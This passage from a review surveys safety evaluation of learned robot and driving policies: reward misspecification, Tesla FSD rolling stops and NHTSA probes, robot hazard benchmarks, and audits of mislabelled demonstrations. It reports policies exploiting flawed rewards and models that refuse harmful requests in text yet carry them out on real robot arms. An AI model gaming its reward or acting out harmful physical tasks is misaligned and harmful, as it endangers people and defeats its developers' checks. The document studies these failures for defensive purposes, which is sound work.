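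In most cases, policies exploited the difference between the flawed and true rewards even though the two agreed fairly well over ordinary runs. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they report did little better than guessing, or did worse than guessing, on at least one of five tasks. The experiments involved no physical robots, and four of the nine flaws did no measurable harm. Still, the results give a reason to repeat safety tests whenever a team trains a larger network, trains for longer or gives the policy finer control, even if the reward stays the same.

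### The value of an incomplete check

The checks are still useful, because a reviewer needs to find only the wrongly ranked pairs of policies that could hurt someone and that training might plausibly reach. Knox and colleagues found a serious error in seven rewards with a single pair of runs, without training anything. They present the checks as a partial evaluation. Nearly all of the checks work equally well on rewards that a person wrote, an algorithm learned or a language model generated.

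The study didn't train policies on corrected rewards, so it doesn't show that a reward which passes the checks produces safer driving. Designers could also raise a collision penalty just enough to pass the comparison with a parked car and leave the rest of the reward unchanged. The checks therefore give better grounds for rejecting a reward than for approving one.

Choosing the right runs to compare is important, and software can help. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for driving situations likely to expose a flaw in a proposed reward. In one situation it found, a nearly empty road with two other cars, the reward led the automated car to crash. A simple measure of difficulty had rated such scenes as easy. The method helped recover a better reward than choosing situations at random or by difficulty, but it was tested with a simulated designer whose true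 reward was known, not a human one.

More recent work turns the comparison with human preferences into a score. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which cites the driving review, measures how closely a reward's ranking of sets of runs matches a person's. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the idea from tuning rewards to learning them. In research on large AI models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the order of the true preferences.

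The 2025 paper acknowledges that this kind of score is only as good as the preferences it is based on. For example, a person ranking runs from video alone could easily miss a dangerous contact force like the scratching robot's 3,000-newton press.

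## Cars that learned from human driving

Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed came from research projects, but Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) runs in customers' cars on public roads. It learned largely from recordings of people driving, and it steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver watches and remains legally responsible. If most drivers in the recordings roll through stop signs, a system trained on them can learn to do the same without any engineer programming it to. Engineers did program an earlier version of FSD to roll through stop signs, so the learned behavior can be compared with the programmed one.

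### A rolling stop in the settings

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars to remove a function it called "rolling stop". According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h) if the driver had enabled the function and the car was already below that speed. The car also had to have sufficient visibility and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road at the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

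Anyone who read this specification could have seen that the car would break the law. A reviewer could also have questioned each condition, for example by pointing out that a car that failed to detect a cyclist would treat the intersection as empty and enter it at up to 2.5 metres per second.

Tesla released the function in October 2020. It discussed the function with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, on 10 and 19 January 2022, and decided on 20 January to disable it. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* said that a software update disabling the function would begin reaching cars in early February. The repair was simple because the program already contained instructions for a full stop, which applied at every stop sign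 once the function was disabled.

A year later, Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla was recalling all 362,758 vehicles with the test version of FSD, and that NHTSA's examples of unsafe behaviour included not coming to a complete stop. Deleting one function evidently hadn't eliminated incomplete stops. This second recall also came before Tesla switched city driving to a single learned network, so an incomplete stop is not in itself evidence that a car was imitating human drivers.

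### The same habit in the training data

Tesla made that change with FSD version 12, which reached most customers in early 2024. Its release notes described one neural network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. What such a network does at a stop sign depends on a very large number of values that training adjusted together and that also affect how it drives elsewhere, so there is no separate rolling-stop function to delete.

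According to a widely repeated account, so few drivers stop fully at stop signs that Tesla had to pick out recordings of full stops for training. Neither the 2022 recall report nor NHTSA's later questions to Tesla mention this, and Tesla's training data isn't public, so the account is hard to check. But any developer who trains a car to imitate ordinary drivers could face the same problem.

Suppose that a developer has 100 recordings of drivers at an empty all-way stop, and only five of the drivers stop fully. A policy that reproduced the recordings accurately would stop fully 5% of the time. To raise this to 99%, training would have to count each full stop w times as heavily as each rolling stop, where

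5w / (5w + 95) = 0.99

This gives w = 1,881. Even then, the policy would roll through one stop in every hundred.

Some imitation methods worsen the problem by training the policy to output the average of the recorded actions. If half the drivers stopped fully and half rolled through at 5 miles per hour, such a policy would roll through at 2.5 miles per hour every time.

The developer could delete every rolling stop, but that would leave only five recordings, perhaps none of them made at night or in rain. The drivers in those five might also have stopped mainly because another car was coming. A policy trained on these recordings could learn to stop for traffic and ignore the sign. A data reviewer would therefore need to count full stops separately for empty and busy intersections.

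Another remedy is to use reinforcement learning and penalize the car for crossing the stop line without stopping, with a penalty large enough to outweigh the time saved. A developer could also leave the policy unchanged and add a separate program that holds the brakes until the car has stopped. That program is easier to review than the network, but it works only if the car detects the sign, and sudden braking could surprise the driver behind.

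### What Tesla's data labellers have described

The closest public evidence about traffic rules in Tesla's training data comes from workers who labelled its video clips. Some said in a Business Insider report, quoted by Quartz, that they were told to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs, which meant not training the system to obey them. One former worker said the idea was to make the car drive like a human. Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former workers, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs*.

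If the accounts are accurate, some illegal turns were a labelling choice that a data review could have caught by reading the workers' instructions. The accounts don't establish what effect the instructions had on the finished software, and they don't cover stop signs or driving straight through a red light.

Reuters interviewed nine other former labellers and a former self-driving engineer in 2026. The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla's self-driving AI won't ride in it* (2026) reports that seven of the nine labellers wouldn't ride in a Tesla using FSD, and that engineers and managers treated speeding as a low-priority problem. Human drivers often speed, so FSD could plausibly have learned to speed by imitating them, but a programmed speed setting could also be the cause.

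The labellers told Reuters that they regularly saw FSD fail at basic tasks, according to Carrier Management (2026). TechSpot adds that the clips, which Tesla uses to train its neural networks, included missed hazards and last-second interventions by drivers. These accounts can't provide a failure rate, because some of the labellers' work was reviewing near misses and a developer has good reason to collect clips of failures.

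### Federal investigations since 2025

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It has since taken up a petition about speeding by Tesla's robotaxis and expanded an older investigation into FSD's performance in poor visibility.

| Subject | Vehicles covered | Reports | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic violations with FSD on | 2,882,566 | 58 in October 2025, 80 by December | Preliminary evaluation; some answers from Tesla due 17 April 2026 |
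| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | 4, with no crashes | Petition under review since 9 October 2026 |
| FSD in glare, fog or dust | 3,203,754 | 9 crashes, one fatal | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |

The first 58 reports included 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries but no deaths, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Most involved cars that entered an intersection on a red light or moved into an opposing lane. In six crashes reported by Tesla, a car ran a red light at an intersection and hit other vehicles, and four of these crashes caused injuries.

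Human drivers run red lights much less often than they roll through empty all-way stops, so copying a common habit is a weaker explanation for why the car ran red lights. Some drivers complained that the car failed to detect or display the correct signal, which suggests a perception problem. In at least some of the crashes, the car appeared to stop fully at the red light and then drive through it. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Something about that intersection, such as the position of its signals or a map error, may have contributed, but NHTSA hasn't published a cause.

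When NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 11 questions in December, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. That total of 80 was up from 58, an increase of 38%, not the 60% that Electrek (2026) gives. These totals can't provide a rate of violations, because drivers don't report every violation and several people may report the same one. NHTSA asked for the number of miles driven with FSD on, which would help in estimating a rate.

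NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) also asked Tesla for causes, failure mechanisms, internal tests and every relevant software change. None of the 11 questions mentions training data. Tesla might have to discuss the data to explain a cause, but NHTSA didn't ask how many recordings showed a particular violation or how workers labelled them.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week before, Tesla told NHTSA that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could process about 300 a day. NHTSA moved the deadline for most questions to 23 February in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). In March it gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its software changes, and in a later memo it extended the deadline for the crash-by-crash answers to 17 April.

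The school-zone case is at an earlier stage. Someone petitioned NHTSA in September 2026 and supplied three video links. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) records the speeding as an allegation, and the agency must first decide whether to grant the petition. No public information connects the case with what the labellers said about speeding.

In its visibility investigation, NHTSA (2026) found additional crashes in Tesla's answers in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had updated the software that recognises poor visibility, but according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may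 have been more.

A software remedy can fall short at other companies too. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, updated its whole fleet by November 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into the remedy because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. An update should therefore count as a fix only after cars have been tested with it. NHTSA is still looking for the cause, so the incidents aren't evidence that a learned habit survived retraining.

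### No published link to training data

No public evidence ties any of these violations to particular recordings or labels. Even when driver assistance is known to have been on, its role is often unclear. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged before a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey. The report does not establish whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, which in its basic form does not stop for stop signs. The car may have failed to detect the sign, detected it and driven on, or been running software that was not designed to stop for it.

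Sometimes the use of FSD is only alleged. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators hadn't independently confirmed his account.

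Federal crash records provide little help. Carmakers must report certain crashes that involve driver assistance, but Tesla blacks out almost everything in the public versions, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Journalists have to match the remaining details with local news reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three deadly crashes found this way. The Office of Senator Markey points out that Tesla may also receive no data when a crash destroys the car's communication equipment.

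### Humanoid robots

Even less is public about humanoid robots, and the evidence is often a short video. In July 2025 the head of a robot-fighting company posted a video of a Unitree H1, a human-sized robot, thrashing violently while it hung from a support. He said his team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet weren't touching the ground. This is plausible, because a policy trained to keep a standing robot balanced may make larger and larger corrections when they have no effect. But he didn't publish logs or training details that would let others check his explanation.

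A video that spread around the start of 2026 appeared to show a smaller Unitree robot kicking a man in the groin while copying his movements through a motion-capture suit. The robot seems to have been copying the man's own kick. A learned policy may have kept the robot balanced, but nothing in the video suggests that the robot had learned to attack anyone.

The best-known legal allegations concern Figure AI, a US maker of humanoid robots. In November 2025 its former head of product safety sued the company in a federal court in California. He alleged that Figure dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said it dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations false. The allegations don't establish whether a learned policy, a conventional program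 or a mechanical fault caused the alleged malfunction.

To judge whether a learned policy was responsible for an incident, outsiders would need several kinds of information:

| Disclosure | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Software version and the parts that were learned | Whether a learned policy controlled the movement |
| Log of what the machine detected and planned, and what any operator did | Whether it misread the situation or chose badly despite reading it correctly |
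| Number of similar training examples, and how people selected and labelled them | Whether the behaviour was common in the data |
| Repeated tests of the same situation after retraining without the suspect examples | Whether those examples contributed to the behaviour |
| Total distance or hours of use | How often the problem occurs |

Investigators could rule out some explanations from a log alone. If it showed that a car had classified a red light as green, they could concentrate on perception. If the car had classified the light as red and still planned to drive on, the training data or the reward would be a more likely source of the error.

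NHTSA has asked Tesla for the software versions, the distances and, for each crash, a log that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. It has also asked for any relevant tests, which would include a retraining experiment only if Tesla had run or planned one. The US crash-reporting order for carmakers doesn't apply to humanoid robots.

Information disclosed to a regulator may still be withheld from the public. Nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that one of Tesla's answers has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole response.

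## Demonstrations that are all harmless and still teach dangerous acts

A robot can learn a dangerous act from demonstrations that are all gentle, correctly labelled and harmless. A reviewer can see a rolling stop in a recording of a human driver, or find a wrong label by comparing a recording with its instruction, but these demonstrations contain no such faults. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested for this risk with pairs of tasks that need the same movements, one safe and one unsafe. For example, a robot that has learned to put a power bank on a tray can use the same skill to put it on a stove.

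Both tasks in a pair share a layout and starting positions, and differ only in the instruction and the objects' roles. If a policy can do the safe task but doesn't do the unsafe one, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

### The test on a real arm

Most of the benchmark runs in simulation, but Chen and colleagues also tested π0, a vision-language-action model, on a Franka Panda robot arm. The five families of tasks involved a baby, fire, mixing substances, valuables, and utensils and a power strip. Each family had two safe instructions and one unsafe one. The researchers ran every instruction 100 times and shifted the objects by up to 5 centimetres between trials. They used a soft mannequin in place of the baby, an unplugged power strip and an unlit cigarette.

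One version of the policy was trained only on safe demonstrations. The other was trained on those demonstrations plus an equal number of refusal examples, in which the arm stops partway through a dangerous task.

| Tasks | Training data | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five families | Safe demonstrations only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| All five families | With refusal examples | 47.4% | 0.4% |
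| Handing an object to a baby | Safe demonstrations only | 89% | 82% |
| Handing an object to a baby | With refusal examples | 83% | 0% |

The policy completed unsafe tasks almost as often as safe ones when trained without refusal examples, but completed only 2 of 500 unsafe trials when trained with them. The overall completion rate for safe tasks hardly changed. It fell by six percentage points in the baby task family, which could be chance. Zero unsafe completions in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would be far too high for a robot that handles knives near children.

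### Why every demonstration passes inspection

In the benchmark's task list, one dangerous task is to move a knife towards a crawling baby. Suppose that a training set contains 100 demonstrations of an arm handing a baby a toy. A reviewer who watches all of them will find a harmless object, a gentle movement and a correct instruction every time. But two rules fit these recordings equally well:

- Carry the named object to the baby.
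- Carry the named object to the baby unless it could injure the baby.

Both rules produce the same movement in all 100 recordings, so behaviour cloning does not favour the second. The rules lead to different movements only when someone names an object such as a knife, and no recording includes such an object. To find the problem, the reviewer has to ask which situations are missing from the dataset.

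Behaviour cloning has no penalties, so developers have to teach a policy not to do something by showing it what to do instead. In Chen and colleagues' refusal examples, the arm begins the task normally and approaches the work area, but returns to its resting position before harm is imminent. Such an example contradicts the first rule, at least for the object it shows.

Evidence from general-purpose models suggests that the language model inside the policy won't reliably supply the missing rule, even though text from the internet makes it clear that babies shouldn't have knives. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) introduced RoboHarm, a set of five harmful robot tasks. Two models that had refused 76% and 100% of the requests in text refused none of their 201 trials on a real robot. According to *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 2 of 100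 harmful instructions on the RoboHarm hardware and carried out 17 of 20 attempts to stab a baby doll. These models controlled the robots without task-specific training, so gaps in a set of demonstrations didn't cause their failures, but the failures do show that a reviewer can't infer safe movement from safe answers in a chat.

More training on safe demonstrations can make a robot policy more dangerous. Early in training, the simulated π0 policy completed 8% of the safe tasks at an electrical outlet and 2% of the unsafe ones. By the end, it completed 47% of the safe tasks and 44% of the unsafe ones. A reviewer who tested only the early version might have mistaken its lack of skill for safety.

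### Failing to finish is not refusing

Chen and colleagues warn against counting every unfinished unsafe task as a refusal. An arm may carry a fork to a power strip and fail only because the fork slips. They therefore recorded how far each simulated run got, including whether the gripper or the object reached a critical area, such as the space around a socket, just before the harm would occur.

These are the results for the outlet task:

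| Policy | Safe task completed | Unsafe task completed | Critical area reached in unsafe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 12% | 11% | 19% |
| VLA-Adapter | 36% | 36% | 46% |
| NORA | 39% | 34% | 62% |
| π0 | 47% | 44% | 80% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed the fewest unsafe tasks, but almost as few safe ones. NORA completed slightly fewer unsafe tasks than VLA-Adapter but reached the critical area much more often. A better grip could let NORA complete many of the unsafe tasks in which it only reached that area.

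The one exception was the unsafe instruction to microwave an egg, for which π0 reached the critical area in 11% of runs, compared with 35% for the matched safe task. The policy might have partly detected the danger, but an egg may also be harder to handle than the safe object.

The same caution applies to the 0.4% completion rate on the real arm, because the arm may have begun the dangerous movement in some of the other 498 runs. Chen and colleagues also labelled the videos for signs that the arm had started the act, and they treat a low completion rate as refusal only if those signs are rare too.

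*LEASH* (2026) counts any attempt to grasp a hazardous object as harm in some types of task, even if the robot stops later. A policy that picked up the knife, carried it halfway to the baby and then turned back would fail under this stricter rule, but would pass if only completed acts counted.

### Generating pictures of danger

Nobody can ethically record robots injuring people, so Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboShackles*, generated the missing examples with software. They started from DROID, an open collection of real robot recordings, and processed each scene in four steps:

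1. A vision-language model described the recording and wrote an instruction for editing its first image.
2. An image editor carried out the instruction, for example by replacing a mug in the gripper with a kitchen knife and placing a human hand where the mug would have gone.
3. The vision-language model wrote a description of the accident that would follow.
4. A video generator produced the clip.

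People then checked the clips and discarded those with impossible motion or mismatched labels. The final dataset has 7,200 hazardous clips in six categories: injury to a hand, injury to a whole person, fire, electricity, water and falling objects. The researchers kept 1,200 of these for testing, with instructions in Chinese, Japanese, English and Swahili. They combined the other 6,000 with 6,000 ordinary DROID demonstrations for training.

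In the hazardous training examples, Yin and colleagues replaced the movements from the generated videos with zeros, so the policy learned to stay still when given a dangerous scene and instruction. The training also discouraged internal predictions of the future that resembled the generated accident.

Yin and colleagues tested thirteen existing models by giving each one the first image of a clip and the instruction, then checking the movement it output, without running it on a robot. Ten of the models output a movement in every test, and the other three did so in at least 95% of tests. The researchers then trained one of those three, World Guidance (WoG), on their dataset. Its unsafe actions fell from 1,187 of 1,200 tests (98.92%) to 116 (9.67%). The remaining rate varied from 0.5% for hands to 18% for falling objects, where the danger is less obvious from the instruction.

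The high rates before training mean that these models almost never responded to a dangerous scene by standing still. Any proposed movement above a small threshold counted as unsafe, including one that would have pulled a knife away from a hand, so the rates don't show that the models would have carried out the harmful acts.

The improvement is also hard to interpret, because the test contained no harmless scenes. A policy that never moved would have scored a perfect 0%. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a comparison policy using only examples of holding still. It completed at most 0.3% of forbidden tasks in simulation, but none of the permitted ones.

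WoG kept most of its ordinary skills. In a separate simulated benchmark, its success rate at picking up a can fell from 92.7% to 74.7%, while its success rate with drawers rose from 50.9% to 63.0%. Most of the reported averages fell by 2 to 10 points, although the figures in the paper's appendix differ slightly and include a small gain in one average.

The policy might also have learned to recognise edited images. In training, every scene that called for no movement had been edited with software, while the scenes that called for normal movement were original recordings. The test scenes were all edited too. Yin and colleagues could check for this by making harmless edits, such as replacing the mug with a banana, and testing whether the robot still moves.

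*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) points out that a low rate of violations may come from indiscriminate refusal, which can itself endanger patients in the robot's care. The study therefore pairs its harmful instructions with harmless ones.

### When standing still is dangerous

RoboShackles counts a response as safe if the first six values of every proposed action stay below 0.01. For many of the models, those values describe the arm's movement and the seventh controls the gripper, which the measure ignores. If an arm were already holding a bottle that it should not place on a rack, the measure would judge its options as follows:

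| Response | Verdict | What happens to the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Arm still, gripper closed | Safe | Stays in the gripper |
| Arm still, gripper opens | Safe | Falls |
| Arm lowers the bottle to the table | Unsafe | Ends up on the table |
| Arm puts the bottle on the rack | Unsafe | Ends up on the rack |

The measure works better for the scenes in the test because their hazards haven't started yet. The sink is full but the tap is off, and the pot is full of oil but the burner is unlit, so a robot that does nothing causes no accident. If the tap were already running, standing still would let the sink overflow, and a robot that froze while pressing too hard on a patient's arm would keep pressing.

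A near-zero output isn't always a near-zero movement, either. The π0 policy in HazardArena outputs target positions, so to stay still it has to output its current position, which the threshold would usually count as movement. The thirteen models in RoboShackles use between 7 and 26 values per step to represent actions, so some of the 100% results may partly reflect how a model represents movement.

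Liu and colleagues tested whether a robot would stop partway through a forbidden task. In simulation, an ordinary policy started the task, and a policy trained to avoid it then took control. Some of the policies trained this way left a stove off when they controlled the robot from the beginning but turned it on in every run when they took over halfway. They had evidently learned not to start the task but had not learned to stop it once it was under way.

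One of the policies had learned from refusal examples, inspired by HazardArena, that show the arm returning to its resting position. After taking over, it still completed 11.6% of the forbidden tasks, and 4.1% of runs involved a physical mishap, such as a dropped object. In two of the three sets of tasks, it also moved the object it was holding by an average of 28 centimetres, which may be harmless if the object is a bottle but not if it is a knife beside a person.

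Liu and colleagues' method replaces the movement at every stage in recordings of the forbidden task with an instruction to hold still and keep the gripper as it was. The resulting policy completed 1.3% of forbidden tasks, with no recorded drops or falls. It kept most of its ordinary skills, with success rates of 96.9% and 93.1% on permitted tasks in two of the sets.

The researchers chose tasks in which holding still was safe, and they tested them only in simulation. They acknowledge that an unstable object or existing contact may require a controlled movement, such as putting the object down or withdrawing. Yin and colleagues likewise plan to collect examples of robots resolving hazards instead of only refusing to act.

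### Checking coverage against a list of hazards

A reviewer could look for missing examples using the method Chen and colleagues used to build HazardArena. They derived seven categories of hazard from ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, and from an earlier Google DeepMind robot system. The categories are electrical, fire, chemical, personal, privacy, property and food hazards. For each category, they listed objects that could cause harm and people or things that could be harmed, then combined these with a few skills, such as placing, inserting and pouring, to produce 51 scenarios.

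A reviewer can apply the same method to a training dataset. A robot with 4 skills, 30 objects and 20 possible targets has 2,400 combinations, which is too many to consider one by one, so the reviewer can group them by property, such as liquids near electrical devices or sharp tools near vulnerable people. For each dangerous combination whose movement the robot has learned, the reviewer then counts the examples that show a safe response.

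For the hypothetical arm that learned to hand toys to a baby, part of the list might look like this:

| Situation | Right response | Examples in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to hand a toy to a baby | Hand it over | 100 |
| Instruction to hand a knife to a baby | Don't start | 0 |
| Instruction to hand a knife to an adult who is cooking | Hand it over, handle first | 0 |
| Baby crawls within reach while the arm holds a knife | Hold still or move the knife away | 0 |

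If developers add refusal examples only for the knife and the baby, the policy may learn to refuse every request that involves a knife, so the training data also needs examples of safe knife use. It should also include examples that begin partway through a dangerous task, because a policy that has learned not to start such a task may still finish one that is already under way.

The list should also include the route, because a robot can carry food to a suitable plate but pass the food through a candle flame on the way. In some tasks, *LEASH* counts a path that overlaps a protected object or area as harm, even if nothing is damaged.

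Someone with relevant expertise should check the list itself. HazardArena lists pouring acid into water as a chemical hazard, but chemists recommend that order for diluting acid because pouring water into concentrated acid can make it boil and spatter. A policy trained to refuse only the listed version would not learn to refuse the more dangerous one. The lists in HazardArena and RoboShackles also focus on which acts are dangerous, so they wouldn't reveal a permitted act done with too much force, such as the scratching robot's 3,000-newton press.

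A separate filter that blocks dangerous actions needs the same kind of review. Chen and colleagues tried one with hand-written rules, which worked perfectly on scenarios built around the same hazards. They also tried a vision-language model as a judge, which caught 83% of unsafe scenes and wrongly blocked 14% of safe ones. In one set of tests, however, it allowed every attempt to throw away valuables such as a gold ring. The arm stops when the filter blocks an action, and one option also opens the gripper, which could drop whatever it is holding.

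Developers can't record a refusal for every dangerous combination, so they need to know whether a policy also refuses combinations it wasn't trained on. To test this, they could leave one hazard, such as scissors, out of the refusal examples, train on the rest and then ask the robot to hand the scissors to the mannequin. Chen and colleagues report no test of this kind, and the new scenes tested in RoboShackles all come from the six categories used in training. Without such a test, a reviewer should assume that the robot may not avoid a listed hazard that has no refusal examples.

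## Demonstrations with the wrong instruction attached

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled more than a million robot recordings from 60 existing datasets. The collection covers 22 types of robot, and 21 institutions contributed to it. If each recording lasts 30 seconds, watching them all once would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work for one person. A large company could pay for that, but most laboratories that train on the collection probably couldn't, and one viewing wouldn't catch every error.

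Some developers check every recording they make. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) reports that quality-control staff reviewed each video against twelve criteria, including unintended contact. Others check samples. *RoboAtom* (2026) describes checking 20 recordings for each combination of dataset and robot. A random sample of 20 will contain no faulty recordings 36% of the time if 5% of the group is faulty, and 82% of the time if 1% is faulty.

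Faulty labels are common enough to matter. *ProcVLM* (2026) reports a manual check of 92,465 recordings that software had divided into labelled steps. Only 33% of those from DROID passed, compared with 77% of those from Open X-Embodiment. The check was strict, since one wrong description or a step boundary more than a second out failed a recording. But the checkers also found that some of DROID's original instructions were missing or too vague. *MolmoAct2* (2026) reports that crowd-sourced collections contain recordings whose only instruction is "Test run". Li and colleagues warn in their survey of vision-language-action safety that somebody could also plant harmful recordings on purpose, since developers may take demonstrations from unvetted sources.

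### A valid movement with the wrong name

Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, study recordings in which the robot does something sensible but the instruction describes a different task. In one example, the robot closes an oven, but the instruction is to open it. Filters for clumsy or failed movements don't catch this because the movement is neither.

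A few such labels could be dangerous. Suppose a training set contains 100 recordings labelled "turn off the stove". In 97 of them, the burner is lit at the start and the arm turns it off. The other three are mislabelled and show the arm lighting the burner.

Those three are the only recordings that combine this instruction with an unlit burner. A policy that fitted the data perfectly would therefore light an unlit burner if someone who wasn't sure whether it was on told the robot to turn it off. A test that always started with a lit burner would not reveal the fault. A reviewer could find it by checking whether the burner was off at the end of every recording with this instruction.

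### How the audit works

Holk and colleagues' method searches for recordings whose label disagrees with the labels of similar recordings. It assumes that most labels are correct and that every label comes from a fixed list of tasks. It uses each sensor stream (the head camera, the wrist camera and the robot's own joint readings) to make a separate estimate of which task the recording shows.

1. A pretrained video model turns each camera's recording into a list of numbers, so that similar recordings get similar lists. A small network does the same for the joint readings and commands, without seeing the instructions.
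2. For each stream, the method finds the 30 most similar recordings and counts their labels, giving closer ones more weight. It also compares the recording with the average of all recordings that have each label. It combines the two results into a probability for each task, and a task needs support from both to score well.
3. The method calculates how reliable each stream is for this particular recording.
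4. It combines the streams, giving reliable ones more weight. If the most probable task differs from the label, it flags the recording and proposes that task as the new label.

The reliability r of a stream depends on how decisive its probabilities are:

r = 1 − H(p) / log C

where C is the number of possible tasks and H(p) is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. A stream that considers every task equally likely gets 0, and one that is certain gets 1. The combined probability of a task is proportional to

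p₁^r₁ × p₂^r₂ × p₃^r₃

so a stream with a reliability near 0 has almost no effect. For one of the three mislabelled stove recordings, with only two possible tasks and something blocking the head camera, the calculation might look like this:

| Stream | "Turn on the stove" | "Turn off the stove" | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Joint readings | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
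| Head camera (blocked) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Combined | 0.82 | 0.18 | |

The label says "turn off", so the method would flag the recording and propose "turn on".

The method treats a stream as reliable if it is decisive, but a decisive stream can still be wrong. The method also depends on the other labels being correct. If an operator misunderstood the task and mislabelled every recording of the stove being lit, the most similar recordings would all have the same wrong label, and the method would flag none of them.

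### Detection and false alarms

The researchers tested the method on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and on 4,240 recordings of real robots. They attached wrong instructions to 30% of the recordings, so they knew which ones the method should find.

The larger real dataset has 2,980 recordings of a robot moving bottles and mugs. In a further 10% of them, the operator had neglected the head camera, so it missed part of the scene. The method can also flag these, by treating a recording as faulty if a stream's reliability is below a threshold:

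| Reliability threshold | Wrong instructions found | Poor camera recordings found | Flagged recordings that were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 (used for the main results) | 99.2% | 30.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 99.2% | 77.8% | 97.3% |

At the threshold of 0.1, about one flagged recording in a thousand was a false alarm. The method found 84.9% of all faulty recordings, and most of those it missed had a camera problem rather than a wrong instruction. It missed about 7 of roughly 890 wrong instructions. At that rate, if 1% of a million recordings had wrong instructions, about 80 of them would remain after the audit, and in the stove example three were enough.

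The method's proposed label was correct for 97.9% of the wrong instructions it detected in this dataset and 94.9% in the other real dataset. Accepting every proposal would have replaced one wrong label with another in about 19 of the bottle and mug recordings. Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors, was almost as good at ranking the recordings by suspicion, but its proposed labels were correct only 67.2% of the time.

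In simulation, the audit's proposed correction was right for every error it correctly detected. That test was easier because the researchers chose which labels to change using the same video model that the audit used. The errors in the real datasets were random. Human errors may follow a pattern, such as a whole session recorded under the wrong name. Holk and colleagues leave naturally occurring errors to future work.

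### Effect on the trained policy

The researchers then trained policies with and without the audit and measured how often they completed their tasks:

| Test | Without audit | With audit |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 58.7% | 77.5% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 70.3% | 76.7% |
| LIBERO-10 | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| LIBERO-Object scenes with a different instruction | 15.0% | 30.9% |
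| Real tabletop tasks, flagged recordings removed | 73.8% | 78.8% |
| Real tabletop tasks, flagged recordings relabelled | 73.8% | 90.0% |
| Real bottle and mug tasks, flagged recordings relabelled | 62.5% | 77.5% |

The audit made little difference on LIBERO-10 and LIBERO-Object. The researchers think policies can often guess those tasks from the scene and ignore the instruction. To test this, they kept the LIBERO-Object scenes and changed the instructions, for example asking for the milk where the training task was to pick up the soup. Without the audit, the policy grasped the object it associated with the scene in 40.3% of runs and the requested object in 28.3%. With the audit, it grasped the associated object in 14.3% of runs and the requested one in 41.4%.

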